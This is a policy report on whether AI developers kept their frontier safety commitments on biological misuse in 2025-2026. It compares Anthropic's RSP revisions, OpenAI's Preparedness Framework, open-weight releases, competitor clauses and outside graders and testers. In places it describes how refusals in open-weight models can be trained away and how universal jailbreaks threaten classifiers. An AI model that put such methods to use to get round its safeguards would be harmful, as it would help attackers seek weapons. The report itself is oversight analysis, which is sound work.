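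None of these safeguards work for an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on a computer that the developer does not control. A developer can publish a classifier to go with the model, as Meta does with its Llama Guard models, but an attacker can leave the classifier out. The developer has no account to ban and no record of the conversation. If researchers discover a new jailbreak, the developer can release a corrected model, but the old copies remain in circulation.

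An open-weight model keeps its trained refusals when it is released, but a user can remove them with further training, as a thief could with a stolen closed model. Securing the weights against theft has no purpose once they are public.

The main options for an open-weight developer are to try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, for example by removing hazardous material from the training data, or to withhold the weights. It must choose before release because it cannot take the model back afterward. A useful test for an open-weight model must therefore measure what the model could do after an attacker has modified it.

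Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, it tested how dangerous they could become if someone deliberately trained them for biological and cyber attacks. Wallace and colleagues reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that their modified version did worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its High threshold, and was only slightly more capable in biology than existing open-weight models.

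This was the right question to ask, but the answer is reassuring only if OpenAI was right not to treat o3 as High. Evidence from SecureBio suggests it was wrong, in which case a model less capable than o3 could still be dangerous. This matters more for gpt-oss than for a closed model, because OpenAI cannot add the missing safeguards later.

### Meta's framework and Llama 4

Meta published its Frontier AI Framework in February 2025, when it was the best-known American developer of open-weight models. The framework focuses on cyberattacks and on chemical and biological weapons, according to Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI* (2025). Meta used the same post to defend publishing model weights, arguing that open release was essential to American leadership in a "fiercely competitive" race.

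Meta's framework sorts models into three risk levels. The company would release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards, restrict a high-risk one to a small group of researchers, and stop developing a critical-risk one. This suits open-weight models better than a promise to add classifiers would, because the main response to danger is to withhold the weights from the public.

Meta counts a model as critical if it would "uniquely" enable an attack that could cause a catastrophe. The threshold therefore depends partly on Meta's rivals, because its model might not be unique if another company has already released one that gives the same help. OpenAI's and Anthropic's competitor clauses have a similar effect, but those companies would have to invoke them, whereas Meta's is part of the definition.

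Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 and did not announce that the model had crossed its high or critical levels. It reported in the model card that it had tested whether Llama 4 could help attackers with chemical and biological weapons, but it published no scores. Kahn and Nolan noted that the card was about as short as Google's first one for Gemini 2.5 Pro and drew similar criticism. Google added the missing details within weeks. Llama 4 may well have been too weak to be dangerous, since it was not among the year's strongest models, but Meta gave the public no way to check its conclusion.

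One advantage of open weights is that outside researchers can test the model without the company's permission and without safeguards interfering. But they can only do so after release, when it is too late to withhold the model if the results are bad.

### The Chinese open-weight developers

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu released many of the strongest open-weight models of 2025. None of them published a safety framework comparable to those of their American rivals. In December, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a review by a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published policies. They included Google, Meta and xAI but no Chinese developer.

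This was not a broken promise for DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot, which were not among the original signatories in Seoul. Zhipu was an original signatory, so it had committed to publishing a framework. Its absence from METR's list 19 months later suggests that it had not done so.

The paper DeepSeek released with R1 in January 2025 reports tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge, but none of whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon. Without published tests, outsiders had no capability threshold, safeguard standard or biological safety case to hold these developers to, though this does not prove that the companies did no tests or that the models were dangerous. Open-weight models also affected other developers' safeguards, because an attacker whom Claude or ChatGPT refused could turn to a downloaded model, if one was good enough.

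### How the developers compare

The main difference in 2025 was between companies that controlled access to their models and companies that gave the weights away. Google and xAI, which controlled access, both published safety reports late, but only xAI appears to have sold a model before adding the biological filters it later judged the model to need.

| Developer and model | Promise | Threshold invoked? | Safeguards at launch | Report at launch? |
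|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4 (May) | ASL-3 unless it can rule out the need | Yes, as a precaution | Classifiers, monitoring, security controls | Yes |
| OpenAI: ChatGPT agent (July) | Safeguards before deploying a High model | Yes, as a precaution | Refusals, monitors, account bans | Yes |
| Google: Gemini 2.5 Pro (March) | Safeguards and a safety case at the critical level | No | Ordinary safeguards | No; first card after 22 days, framework results after 34 |
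| Google: Gemini 2.5 Deep Think (August) | The same | Alert threshold reached; precaution applied | Measures against dangerous answers, monitoring, account bans | Yes |
| xAI: Grok 4 (July) | Draft intention to have "adequate safeguards" before general release | No capability threshold set | Biological filters apparently added days later | No; card dated six weeks later |
| Meta: Llama 4 (April) | No public release of a high-risk model | No | Refusals and optional filters, which users can remove | Yes, but without biological scores |
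| OpenAI: gpt-oss (August) | Safeguards before deploying a High model | No, even after hostile training | Refusals, which users can remove | Yes |
| DeepSeek: DeepSeek-R1 (January) | No published framework | No | Refusals, which users can remove | Technical paper without biological misuse tests |

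## Did the developers rewrite their promises as the thresholds came near?

The first two companies to invoke a biological threshold both changed their promises shortly beforehand. Anthropic narrowed its security standard eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI replaced its framework three months before it treated ChatGPT agent as High capability. Both companies retained the central promise to put safeguards against biological misuse on any model that reached the threshold. The changes weakened other promises, such as those about how well Anthropic would protect its model weights from its own staff and what each company would do if a rival was careless.

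These were the main revisions:

| Date | Document | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | RSP 1.0 | First version |
| October 2024 | RSP 2.0 | General standards replace lists of safeguards; wider competitor clause |
| 31 March 2025 | RSP 2.1 | New higher thresholds; no more promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 15 April 2025 | Preparedness Framework, version 2 | New test for release; first competitor clause; fewer risks covered |
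| 14 May 2025 | RSP 2.2 | Security standard excludes more insiders |
| 24 February 2026 | RSP 3.0 | No more unilateral promise to hold back inadequately protected models |
| April to July 2026 | RSP 3.1 to 3.4 | Revised thresholds and review procedures |

Anthropic's October 2024 revision loosened some promises but strengthened another. It replaced the list of exact safeguards that ASL-3 would need with a general standard, which gave the company more discretion, and it doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of testing to six months. Anthropic (2026) explains in its public log of changes that the latest round had finished three days late and that the company wanted to avoid rushed tests. But the revision also required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough below a threshold. That rule later obliged the company to apply stronger safeguards to Opus 4 without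 proof that the model was dangerous.

### The insider exclusion

Under ASL-3, Anthropic had to protect the model's weights against outside thieves and most insiders. Until May 2025, the only insiders the standard explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning employees whom a very capable government had recruited or coerced. Version 2.2 excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders", a group that covered any employee who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights.

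Anthropic called this a "minor revision" to a footnote. In the policy's list of changes, it said that the biological danger it had in mind required many people to get an unguarded model, and it thought a universal jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft was. It also argued that few employees could steal the weights, so they made little difference to the overall risk.

The first reason is plausible for an amateur with a science degree, who has no realistic way to steal the weights. But a thief might steal a valuable model for commercial reasons and then sell or leak it. The second reason depends on how many employees the exclusion covers. If "systems that process model weights" include the computers that researchers use every day, it could cover a large share of the technical staff. Criminals often break into a company by taking over an employee's account. Anthropic still had to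 protect the weights against criminals, and it is hard to see how it could do that well if an employee's access was enough to steal them.

The timing made critics suspect that Anthropic had already broken the old standard. The policy required ASL-3 security as soon as the company could no longer rule out that a model needed it. If Anthropic reached that point with Opus 4 before 14 May, and its security met only the new standard, the company was out of compliance until the new version took effect.

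There are also innocent explanations:

- Anthropic may have had temporary measures that met the old standard but were too costly to keep up.
- A late security review may have found a shortfall, which the company covered with temporary restrictions until it changed the policy.
- Anthropic may have reached its conclusion about Opus 4 only after 14 May. This would have left it very little time before the launch, although it had been preparing the safeguards for months.

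Outsiders can't tell which of these is true, if any. The most useful evidence came nine months later from Holden Karnofsky, the early proponent of if-then commitments, who had joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work on the policy. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalled that people had disagreed about what the security standard meant. Some believed even a skilled employee with authorised access should be unable to steal the weights, which he considered unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. Others believed the standard didn't cover sophisticated insiders, and he thought Anthropic probably met this weaker version even without its limits on how fast data could leave its systems.

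Karnofsky's account suggests real confusion, which makes deliberate evasion less likely. However, the stricter reading fits the old text better, since that text excluded only the most sophisticated insiders working for states. On that reading, Anthropic probably could not have met its standard by May, and it changed the standard instead of delaying the model. To its credit, the company published the change and its reasons, but the change was not "minor".

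### The missing tests for ASL-4

Anthropic had also promised in 2023 that by the time it reached ASL-3, it would have defined ASL-4, the next level of protection. That way, it would decide what the next danger would look like, and how to detect it, before building a model that might pose it. On the day Opus 4 launched, Lovely argued in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* that the company had dropped this promise.

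An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the 2023 policy was "outdated" and that the October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked. After Lovely published the article, the company added that its current policy did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. Lovely pointed out that Anthropic had also promised to define "warning sign evaluations", tests that would show a model getting close to those thresholds, before it trained an ASL-3 model. The policy in force in May 2025 did not contain these evaluations.

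Lovely was right that Anthropic had dropped the promise. In the list of changes for version 2.1, Anthropic wrote that it had "decided not to maintain" the commitment. It argued that dangerous abilities do not arrive in neat levels, and promised instead to reconsider all its thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. The argument is reasonable, but a reader could easily have missed the change because the summary on Anthropic's website described the new commitment without mentioning the old one. Lovely later corrected the article to note that a marked-up copy of the policy, linked from the same page, did discuss the change.

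The practical effect on Opus 4 was probably small, because version 2.1 had added a higher weapons threshold and Anthropic tested Opus 4 against it before release. That threshold was for a model that could substantially help a moderately resourced state programme. The larger gap was that Anthropic expected a model that crossed it to need ASL-4 safeguards but had not worked out what those were.

The spokesperson disputed that Anthropic could change the policy at any time. Its board had to approve every revision after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that Anthropic set up to hold the company to its public mission. This makes revisions slower and more deliberate, but everyone who approves them is part of the company's own governance. Lovely also noted that the Trust was supposed to have appointed three of five directors by November 2024, while Anthropic's website listed only four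 directors in total in May 2025.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Before April 2025, OpenAI could deploy a model only if it rated the model's risk after safeguards as "medium" or lower. Fortune (2025) reported that under the new framework OpenAI would consider releasing a "high risk" model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. It would also consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one.

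For biology, this part of the change was smaller than it sounds, because the old rule also allowed OpenAI to sell a model with dangerous abilities if safeguards brought the risk down to medium. The new framework changed how the company had to show that the safeguards were good enough. Previously, it repeated its tests of dangerous ability on the version with safeguards. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in the new framework, and it was right, because a model that refuses a test question may still answer it after a jailbreak. OpenAI now assesses each safeguard separately, and its Safety Advisory Group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

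The new method suits the problem better, but it makes the promise harder to enforce. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the revision, calls the standard for High models "super vague" because OpenAI did not say how much assurance would be enough. The old rating also depended on OpenAI's own judgment, but it had a fixed limit, so a critic could at least have argued that a particular score was too high.

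OpenAI removed or downgraded several other parts of the framework:

- It dropped persuasion, the risk that a model could manipulate people on a large scale, and said it would handle this through its usage rules and investigations of misuse. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing.
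- It moved nuclear and radiological weapons to a list of subjects for research, for which it does not set thresholds. It reasoned that making a nuclear weapon takes classified knowledge and scarce materials, and that it could not fully study the risk outside a classified setting.
- It gave lower priority to safety drills, in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards.
- It abolished the "low" and "medium" ratings because they "were not operationally involved" in its work. This is an odd explanation, since its limit for releases had been "medium".

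Some changes made the framework stronger, such as a new requirement that OpenAI write a Safeguards Report for any High model. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) described the revision as bringing "stronger requirements" for minimising risk. This describes the procedure fairly, but OpenAI could now also relax the safeguards themselves in response to a rival.

OpenAI's first framework, from 2023, had no competitor clause. Under the new one, if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability and no comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that lowering its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's, and share information to support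 that claim.

These conditions are demanding, but rivals can also influence OpenAI's decisions without triggering them. OpenAI lists "the baseline risk from other deployments" among the factors its Safety Advisory Group considers when judging whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. This includes other companies' models that have crossed the thresholds, and whatever is publicly known about those models' safeguards. The group could therefore accept somewhat weaker safeguards because a competitor's are weak, and OpenAI would not have to announce the adjustment.

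There is no public sign that OpenAI has used the competitor clause. It would have had to announce doing so, and it described the safeguards on ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex as those for High capability, not as a reduced version. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) still called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, while publishing a second framework explaining how it complied with new rules in California and the European Union. The second framework covers "harmful manipulation", which is close to the persuasion risk that OpenAI had removed a year earlier.

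### When does a rival's carelessness justify weaker safeguards?

The competitor clauses rely on marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what already exists. If an attacker can already get the same help from a badly guarded model, blocking them on another model may achieve little. Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) examined this reasoning in *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research non-profit in London. They found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published frameworks, including Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, referred to it explicitly or implicitly.

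Anthropic's clause had become much broader. In 2023 the company allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024 it could do so if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and in a way that posed a serious risk. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. Unlike OpenAI, it did not promise to remain more careful than the rival.

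For misuse, Williams and colleagues identify three conditions for the total risk to stay the same when a company lowers its safeguards to the level of an equally capable rival:

- Attackers know that the rival's model can help them. They may have heard only of the most famous chatbots.
- They can switch to it easily. An open-weight model, for example, may need expensive hardware and technical skill.
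- They gain nothing from using both models together. This is unlikely, because models have different strengths.

Suppose 100 people want help with a weapon, but only 40 of them know about a careless company's model and are able to use it. If the maker of a famous chatbot then removes its safeguards, the number who can get help rises from 40 to 100. The chatbot's safeguards therefore still mattered, even though a dangerous model was already available.

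A company would also struggle to work out whether the rival's model has crossed the threshold, whether its safeguards are weaker, and what would happen to the total risk. Anthropic could not determine whether its own Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, even with full access to the model. It would know far less about a competitor's model, and competitors keep some of their safeguards secret. Williams and colleagues add that a company under commercial pressure may be too ready to believe that its rivals are careless.

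Even accurate judgments could lower standards across the industry. This could happen quickly, if one careless company weakened its protection and the others followed. OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than the rival slows such a decline but does not prevent it, because every company could end up only slightly more protective than the least careful one. Standards could also fall slowly, if each company accepted an increase in risk that looked too small to matter. Ten successive increases of 5 percent would raise the total risk by 63 percent, although each one might not count as "meaningfully" increasing it.

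The fixed baselines in the capability thresholds, 2021 for OpenAI and 2023 for Anthropic, help prevent this. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* warns about shifting from fixed baselines to ones that include the riskiest models already available. The competitor clauses allow such a shift after a model has crossed the threshold. The model still counts as dangerous, but the safeguards required for it depend on what other developers are selling.

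Companies also have selfish reasons not to use a competitor clause. A company that recognises a danger, installs safeguards and later weakens them would struggle to argue in court that the harm was unforeseeable. Williams and colleagues compare this with the case of a worker who develops cancer after working in several asbestos mines. In some jurisdictions each mine is liable, even though precautions at only one mine would not have saved the worker.

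### Anthropic gives up its unilateral promise

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote almost all of its policy. Until then it had promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless it had safeguards that kept the risk acceptable, and to pause if it could not build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 does not contain this promise. It separates the steps Anthropic plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations unilaterally.

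Anthropic calls this a collective action problem because the result depends on what every developer does, and one developer's restraint may achieve little. If a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful developer can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. So the world could end up less safe. Anthropic acknowledged that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

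Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, had been pushing for it since February 2025, three months before Opus 4. His main practical argument was about the next set of thresholds, where he thought the old policy would have required Anthropic to protect its weights against state-backed attackers and perhaps to make its models resist those attackers' jailbreaks. Company leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant abilities within two years. He saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing, potentially for years, or slowing down to a similar degree.

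Karnofsky also doubted that a pause would persuade anyone else to act. More than nine months after activating ASL-3, and after a large randomised trial, Anthropic had no compelling evidence that the biological risk was low or that it was high. He expected this "grey zone" to last a long time, and thought a company that paused during it would look alarmist while its competitors moved ahead.

Karnofsky also argued that a company's staff have a strong reason not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if that finding could force the company to stop. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments, but he had felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that its models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. If-then commitments in general have this weakness. The more a company stands to lose if a model reaches a threshold, the less anyone should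 trust the company alone to decide whether it has. Dropping the consequences removes some of the pressure, but giving the decision to an outside body might do so too.

Some critics saw the rewrite as a broken promise. One commenter on Karnofsky's post recounted more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees described the policy as binding the company. Karnofsky accepted that Anthropic was responsible for this impression, but pointed out that the company could always revise the policy. Both sides are right, but the policy's main point was its promise to hold back dangerous models, and the escape clause was in a footnote.

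Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They thought Anthropic had three options if it could not build adequate safeguards: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and then use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They preferred the last because using the clause would have given the company a reason to claim it was adding little risk even if it was adding a lot. They also valued two new documents. In the Risk Reports, due every three to six months, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it is going ahead. In the Frontier Safety Roadmap, it sets itself non-binding public goals.

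Williams and Freund make a convincing case for openness, but it does not show that Anthropic had to give up so much. They thought the company could have made more unconditional commitments, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals. They worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without adding similar reports. They also thought that if only collective action can solve the problem, Anthropic should have been campaigning harder for regulation.

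### What version 3.0 requires for biological weapons

Anthropic kept its existing biological safeguards and strengthened its commitment to them. It promised to "maintain or improve" its ASL-3 protections for models that could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds to make and use known types of chemical or biological weapon. These protections include classifiers at least as robust as its first set, a bounty programme and security controls. The old policy's escape clause applied to everything, including ASL-3, but the new commitment does not depend on what rivals do. Williams and Freund note that it is unclear whether Anthropic would pause if it failed to meet this commitment.

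Anthropic weakened its promise for more dangerous models. It had expected the next weapons threshold to require ASL-4 protection. In version 3.0 it promises only to extend safeguards at least as strong as ASL-3 to a wider range of uses, and to advise policymakers on how to detect the most worrying threats. Security at the fourth of RAND's five levels, which would protect model weights against state-level attackers, is now a recommendation to the industry. Anthropic also removed radiological and nuclear weapons from its thresholds without explaining why.

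In place of the old escape clause, Anthropic made three commitments that depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and clearly no rival is close | To delay as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| All rivals with such models, or close to them, can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall protection, and delay as needed until it can |
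| A rival has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Under the old policy, as Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic started with a high standard and could lower it if rivals were careless. It now starts with a lower standard and raises it if rivals are careful or far behind. Before, Anthropic had to show that its competitors were failing on safety in order to lower the standard. Now there must be strong evidence that they are succeeding before the standard rises, and this is harder to get because companies keep so much of their safety work private. Karnofsky described these commitments as a way to signal intentions and thought their benefits and drawbacks were both fairly small.

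These commitments also do little for biological safety. "Highly capable" refers to a model that can greatly accelerate AI research, so a model could be extremely dangerous in biology without triggering either of the first two commitments. Only the third could directly improve the biological classifiers, and it does not require Anthropic to hold back a model while catching up.

Anthropic added a procedure for the kind of reasoning that worried GovAI. If it decides to go ahead partly because it contributes little to a high industry-wide risk, it must publish what it knows about its rivals' abilities and safeguards, and explain how comparing itself with them affected its decision. If the comparison plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve the report. These checks make it harder to lower standards quietly, but they do not limit how much risk the company may accept.

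Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026 and kept the commitment to ASL-3 protections each time. In version 3.1, it made clear that it could still pause even where the policy did not require it to. Version 3.2 let the Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

Version 3.3 changed the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. In February, the threshold applied to models that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Since May, it has applied to models that can replace one of the few hundred world-leading specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to create a weapon capable of harm comparable to COVID-19. The new threshold also covers less destructive weapons, but it requires the model to give much more help.

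In version 3.4, Anthropic reduced the number of employees who must receive the fully unredacted Risk Reports. It had shared them with all staff with regular clearance, but now it must share them with at least 200 people. It cited its growth and the sensitivity of some of the material. The same version requires Anthropic to disclose publicly, in general terms, where it has redacted a report.

### Did the terms stay the same?

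The third test of a kept promise compares Anthropic's terms in February 2025, when it first saw the threshold coming, with its terms in May. Anthropic passes on deployment safeguards, because the standard did not change in that period and the company built classifiers to meet it. It fails on security, because that standard changed at the last moment in the company's favour. In its 2026 rewrite, which came too late to affect this result, Anthropic similarly withdrew its promise for the next weapons threshold before announcing that any model had reached it.

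OpenAI's written policy fails the test more clearly, because the company replaced its rule for releasing models after warning that they were "on the cusp" of the threshold. The change probably had less effect in practice in 2025, since ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 might well have passed the old rule too. They would have refused many of the dangerous questions when OpenAI repeated its tests with the safeguards on. But the old rule would have blocked the launch of a model that still rated above "medium" with its safeguards on, whereas the new one lets OpenAI's leadership decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable and take competitors' safeguards into account.

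## Can outsiders tell whether the safeguards are real?

An outsider may want to know whether a safeguard exists, whether it meets the standard the company promised, and whether it would stop a real attacker. The first is the easiest to check. Anyone can find out that Claude Opus 4 has biological classifiers, because Anthropic published a long description of them and users sometimes see them cut off an answer. It is much harder to tell whether the classifiers meet the promised standard, because Anthropic judged that itself.

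There is some evidence on whether the safeguards work, but most of it reaches the public through the companies. Bengio and colleagues found in 2026 that little was known about how well safeguards hold up in real use, and that developers differ widely in how much they share. The absence of a known attack doesn't show that the safeguards work, because so few people try to make biological weapons that a year would probably pass without an AI-assisted attack even if the safeguards were poor.

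Bug bounties could provide better evidence. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and in spring 2026 OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to succeed on all five of its biological questions, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a non-profit's twice-yearly grading of AI companies. But both companies make participants sign non-disclosure agreements. Publishing a working jailbreak would be reckless, but under these agreements the public also doesn't learn how many people tried and how many succeeded unless the company reports it. xAI's bounty programme excludes model behaviour, so it offers no reward for a biological jailbreak of Grok.

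### Why weight security is the hardest to see

Customers can ask a chatbot a forbidden question and see what happens, but they can't see how a company secures its model weights, including which employees have access to them or how fast a file could leave the network. To test these controls properly, an outsider would need permission to attack the company's internal systems. A failure may also stay hidden. A thief who copies the weights leaves the originals in place, so the company might not notice the theft, and if it does, it might not announce it.

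Most companies could reveal more about their security than they do, though some secrecy makes sense because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Stelling and colleagues reviewed twelve safety frameworks and found that Amazon described its security over nearly three pages, including its encryption standards, while xAI wrote only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". Only Anthropic and OpenAI described a substantive process for outsiders to verify that their security was good enough, and each scored just 25 percent for it.

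Google's security promise is more clearly defined because it uses a scale written by RAND rather than by Google, but outsiders must rely on Google's own claim that it reached the required level.

### What the graders measured

Three groups have graded the companies on their promises or their safety work more generally. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers eight promises that 16 companies made to the US government in 2023 and 2024. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company limits access to its model weights to relevant staff. A company got a point for each question if its own public documents showed that the answer was yes. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest. OpenAI came first with 83 percent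 and Apple last with 13 percent.

Weight security had the lowest average of the eight promises, at 17 percent. Eleven companies, including Meta, scored zero, and none of the other five got more than two points out of three. (One passage in the paper gives an average of 22.9 percent, which is impossible with these scores.) A zero means the researchers found no public evidence, so a company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Some of the eleven hardly develop models. Only one of the eight promises was about public reporting, so a company could have kept the other seven without publishing evidence. It could also have earned a point for describing a safeguard that works badly. The evidence stops at the end of 2024, so it covers none of the biological safeguards of 2025.

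Stelling and colleagues, most of them at the non-profit SaferAI, scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The median score was 18 percent. The criteria were demanding, since even a framework combining the best parts of all twelve would have scored only 54 percent. Still, most companies could have improved a great deal by copying their rivals. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and SaferAI had helped write its framework.

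Two of their findings help explain why compliance is so hard to check. No company scored above 10 percent for setting a measurable target for its misuse safeguards, such as a maximum success rate for jailbreaks. Such a low score seems harsh for xAI, which set a limit of answering 1 in 20 restricted questions, but is fair for companies that promised only to "sufficiently minimize" a risk. All twelve companies also scored zero for committing to let outside testers report what they find without interference.

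The Future of Life Institute ran the broadest assessment. Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a company survey that five of the nine answered. The experts decided for themselves how to weight the indicators. Many, such as watermarking and military contracts, have little to do with biological misuse. On risk assessment, which is more relevant, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+, Meta a D+ and xAI a D−.

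| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | White House promises | Text of safety frameworks | Safety practices in general |
| Companies | 16 | 12 | 9 |
| Evidence | Companies' public documents to the end of 2024 | The frameworks alone, before Anthropic's 2026 rewrite | Public material and survey answers to June 2026 |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | 2.66 out of 4.3 |
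| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | 2.28 |
| Google | 77% | 20% | 2.01 |
| Meta | 67% | 21% | 1.32 |
| xAI | Not graded | 16% | 0.65 |

OpenAI scored 83 percent on its promises to the White House because it had published evidence of keeping most of them. Its framework still scored only 33 percent because it falls far short of the standards in more established high-risk industries.

The graders disagree about Google and Meta. Stelling and colleagues put Meta one point ahead because its framework sets out concrete threat scenarios, while Google's leaves more to the company's discretion. The Future of Life Institute and Stein-Perlman's site, AI Lab Watch, both put Google well ahead. AI Lab Watch gave Google 20 percent and Meta 5. These two also looked at what the companies do, including their research and model cards. That approach is more useful for biological misuse, because Meta published no biological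 scores for Llama 4, however well it described the threats. The one-point gap also means little because Stelling and colleagues had to choose between scores such as 25 and 50 percent on each criterion.

Outside assessors agree more closely about the direction of change. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies had weakened their commitments without clear justification. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers added Google DeepMind and Meta to the companies that had weakened or dropped promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took the institute's index as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

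None of the three groups inspected a company from the inside. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it could not assess how companies protect their model weights and had to assume their official reports were true. Grades like these therefore reward companies that write a lot about their safeguards, whether or not the safeguards are good.

### What government and independent testers can see

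Outside testers can see more than the graders because companies give them access to models before release. Two of the most important are the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), known until 2025 as the US AI Safety Institute. Another tester, SecureBio, mainly measures what a model can do in biology. Its results helped outsiders judge whether OpenAI had invoked its threshold in time. The UK institute has also tried to break the safeguards themselves, and its work on ChatGPT agent is the best public evidence that anyone outside OpenAI closely examined that product's safeguards.

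OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in some detail how it worked with testers on GPT-5.5, a 2026 model. It reported that CAISI and the UK institute both tested the model's safeguards and its biological, chemical and cyber abilities, while SecureBio tested its biological abilities. The highest level of access was to a version without refusal training or filters. The UK institute also saw unpublished material, including the design of OpenAI's monitor and its policy on biological content. The longest any tester had continuous access was two to three weeks, while a patient attacker could spend months.

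Taxpayers fund the two government bodies. OpenAI offers to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and it stated that payment never depends on the results. It reported no financial ties with CAISI, the UK institute or METR. It did not include SecureBio in that list, though it reported no governance ties with it. The Future of Life Institute counted payment by developers as a limit on testers' independence. That concern is reasonable, but payment alone doesn't discredit a result, and companies also pay their financial auditors. Access may matter more, because even an unpaid tester needs the company's cooperation to see the next model before release.

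The companies also have a great deal of control over what testers publish. The index gives these arrangements for the leading models it assessed:

| Company and model | Outside testers for biology | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-5.5 | CAISI, UK AI Security Institute, SecureBio | Free for tests on the released model; OpenAI must approve pre-release results |
| Anthropic: Claude Opus 4.7 | None listed | Allowed after Anthropic's review and possible redactions |
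| Google: Gemini 3.1 Pro | Outside experts, not matched to subjects | Google publishes its own summary |
| Meta: Muse Spark | SecureBio, Deloitte, Faculty AI, Frontier Design | Not stated |
| xAI: Grok 4.1 | None listed | Not stated |

The index gives Anthropic its highest overall grade but lists no outsider who tested Opus 4.7 for biological risks before release. The UK institute tested the model for cyber abilities and signs of misalignment.

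A company can review a report without distorting it. METR published its own findings on an OpenAI model and wrote that OpenAI's review had not changed the report's conclusions or tone. But outsiders can judge only the reports that are published. Some government findings also stay private because the governments prefer it, so the public may fund a test without learning the result.

A published test result may not describe the model that was released. Google told the Future of Life Institute that it had made "very minor" changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro after testing it, and that the model card's summary had not mentioned them. The changes were probably harmless, but readers of the card couldn't have known about them. Companies also aren't bound by testers' findings, so OpenAI could launch GPT-5 while it was still fixing a flaw that the UK institute had found. None of the outside tests in the index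 covered the security of the companies' model weights.

Independent researchers can also compare models from different companies. In FAR.AI's *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) found that protection varies greatly by company and by type of risk.

### Why an honest company can still be unconvincing

A company might report that it met its own standard even if it had fallen short. Its staff want to launch the model, and a vague standard, such as Anthropic's old rule on insiders, gives them room to conclude in good faith that they can.

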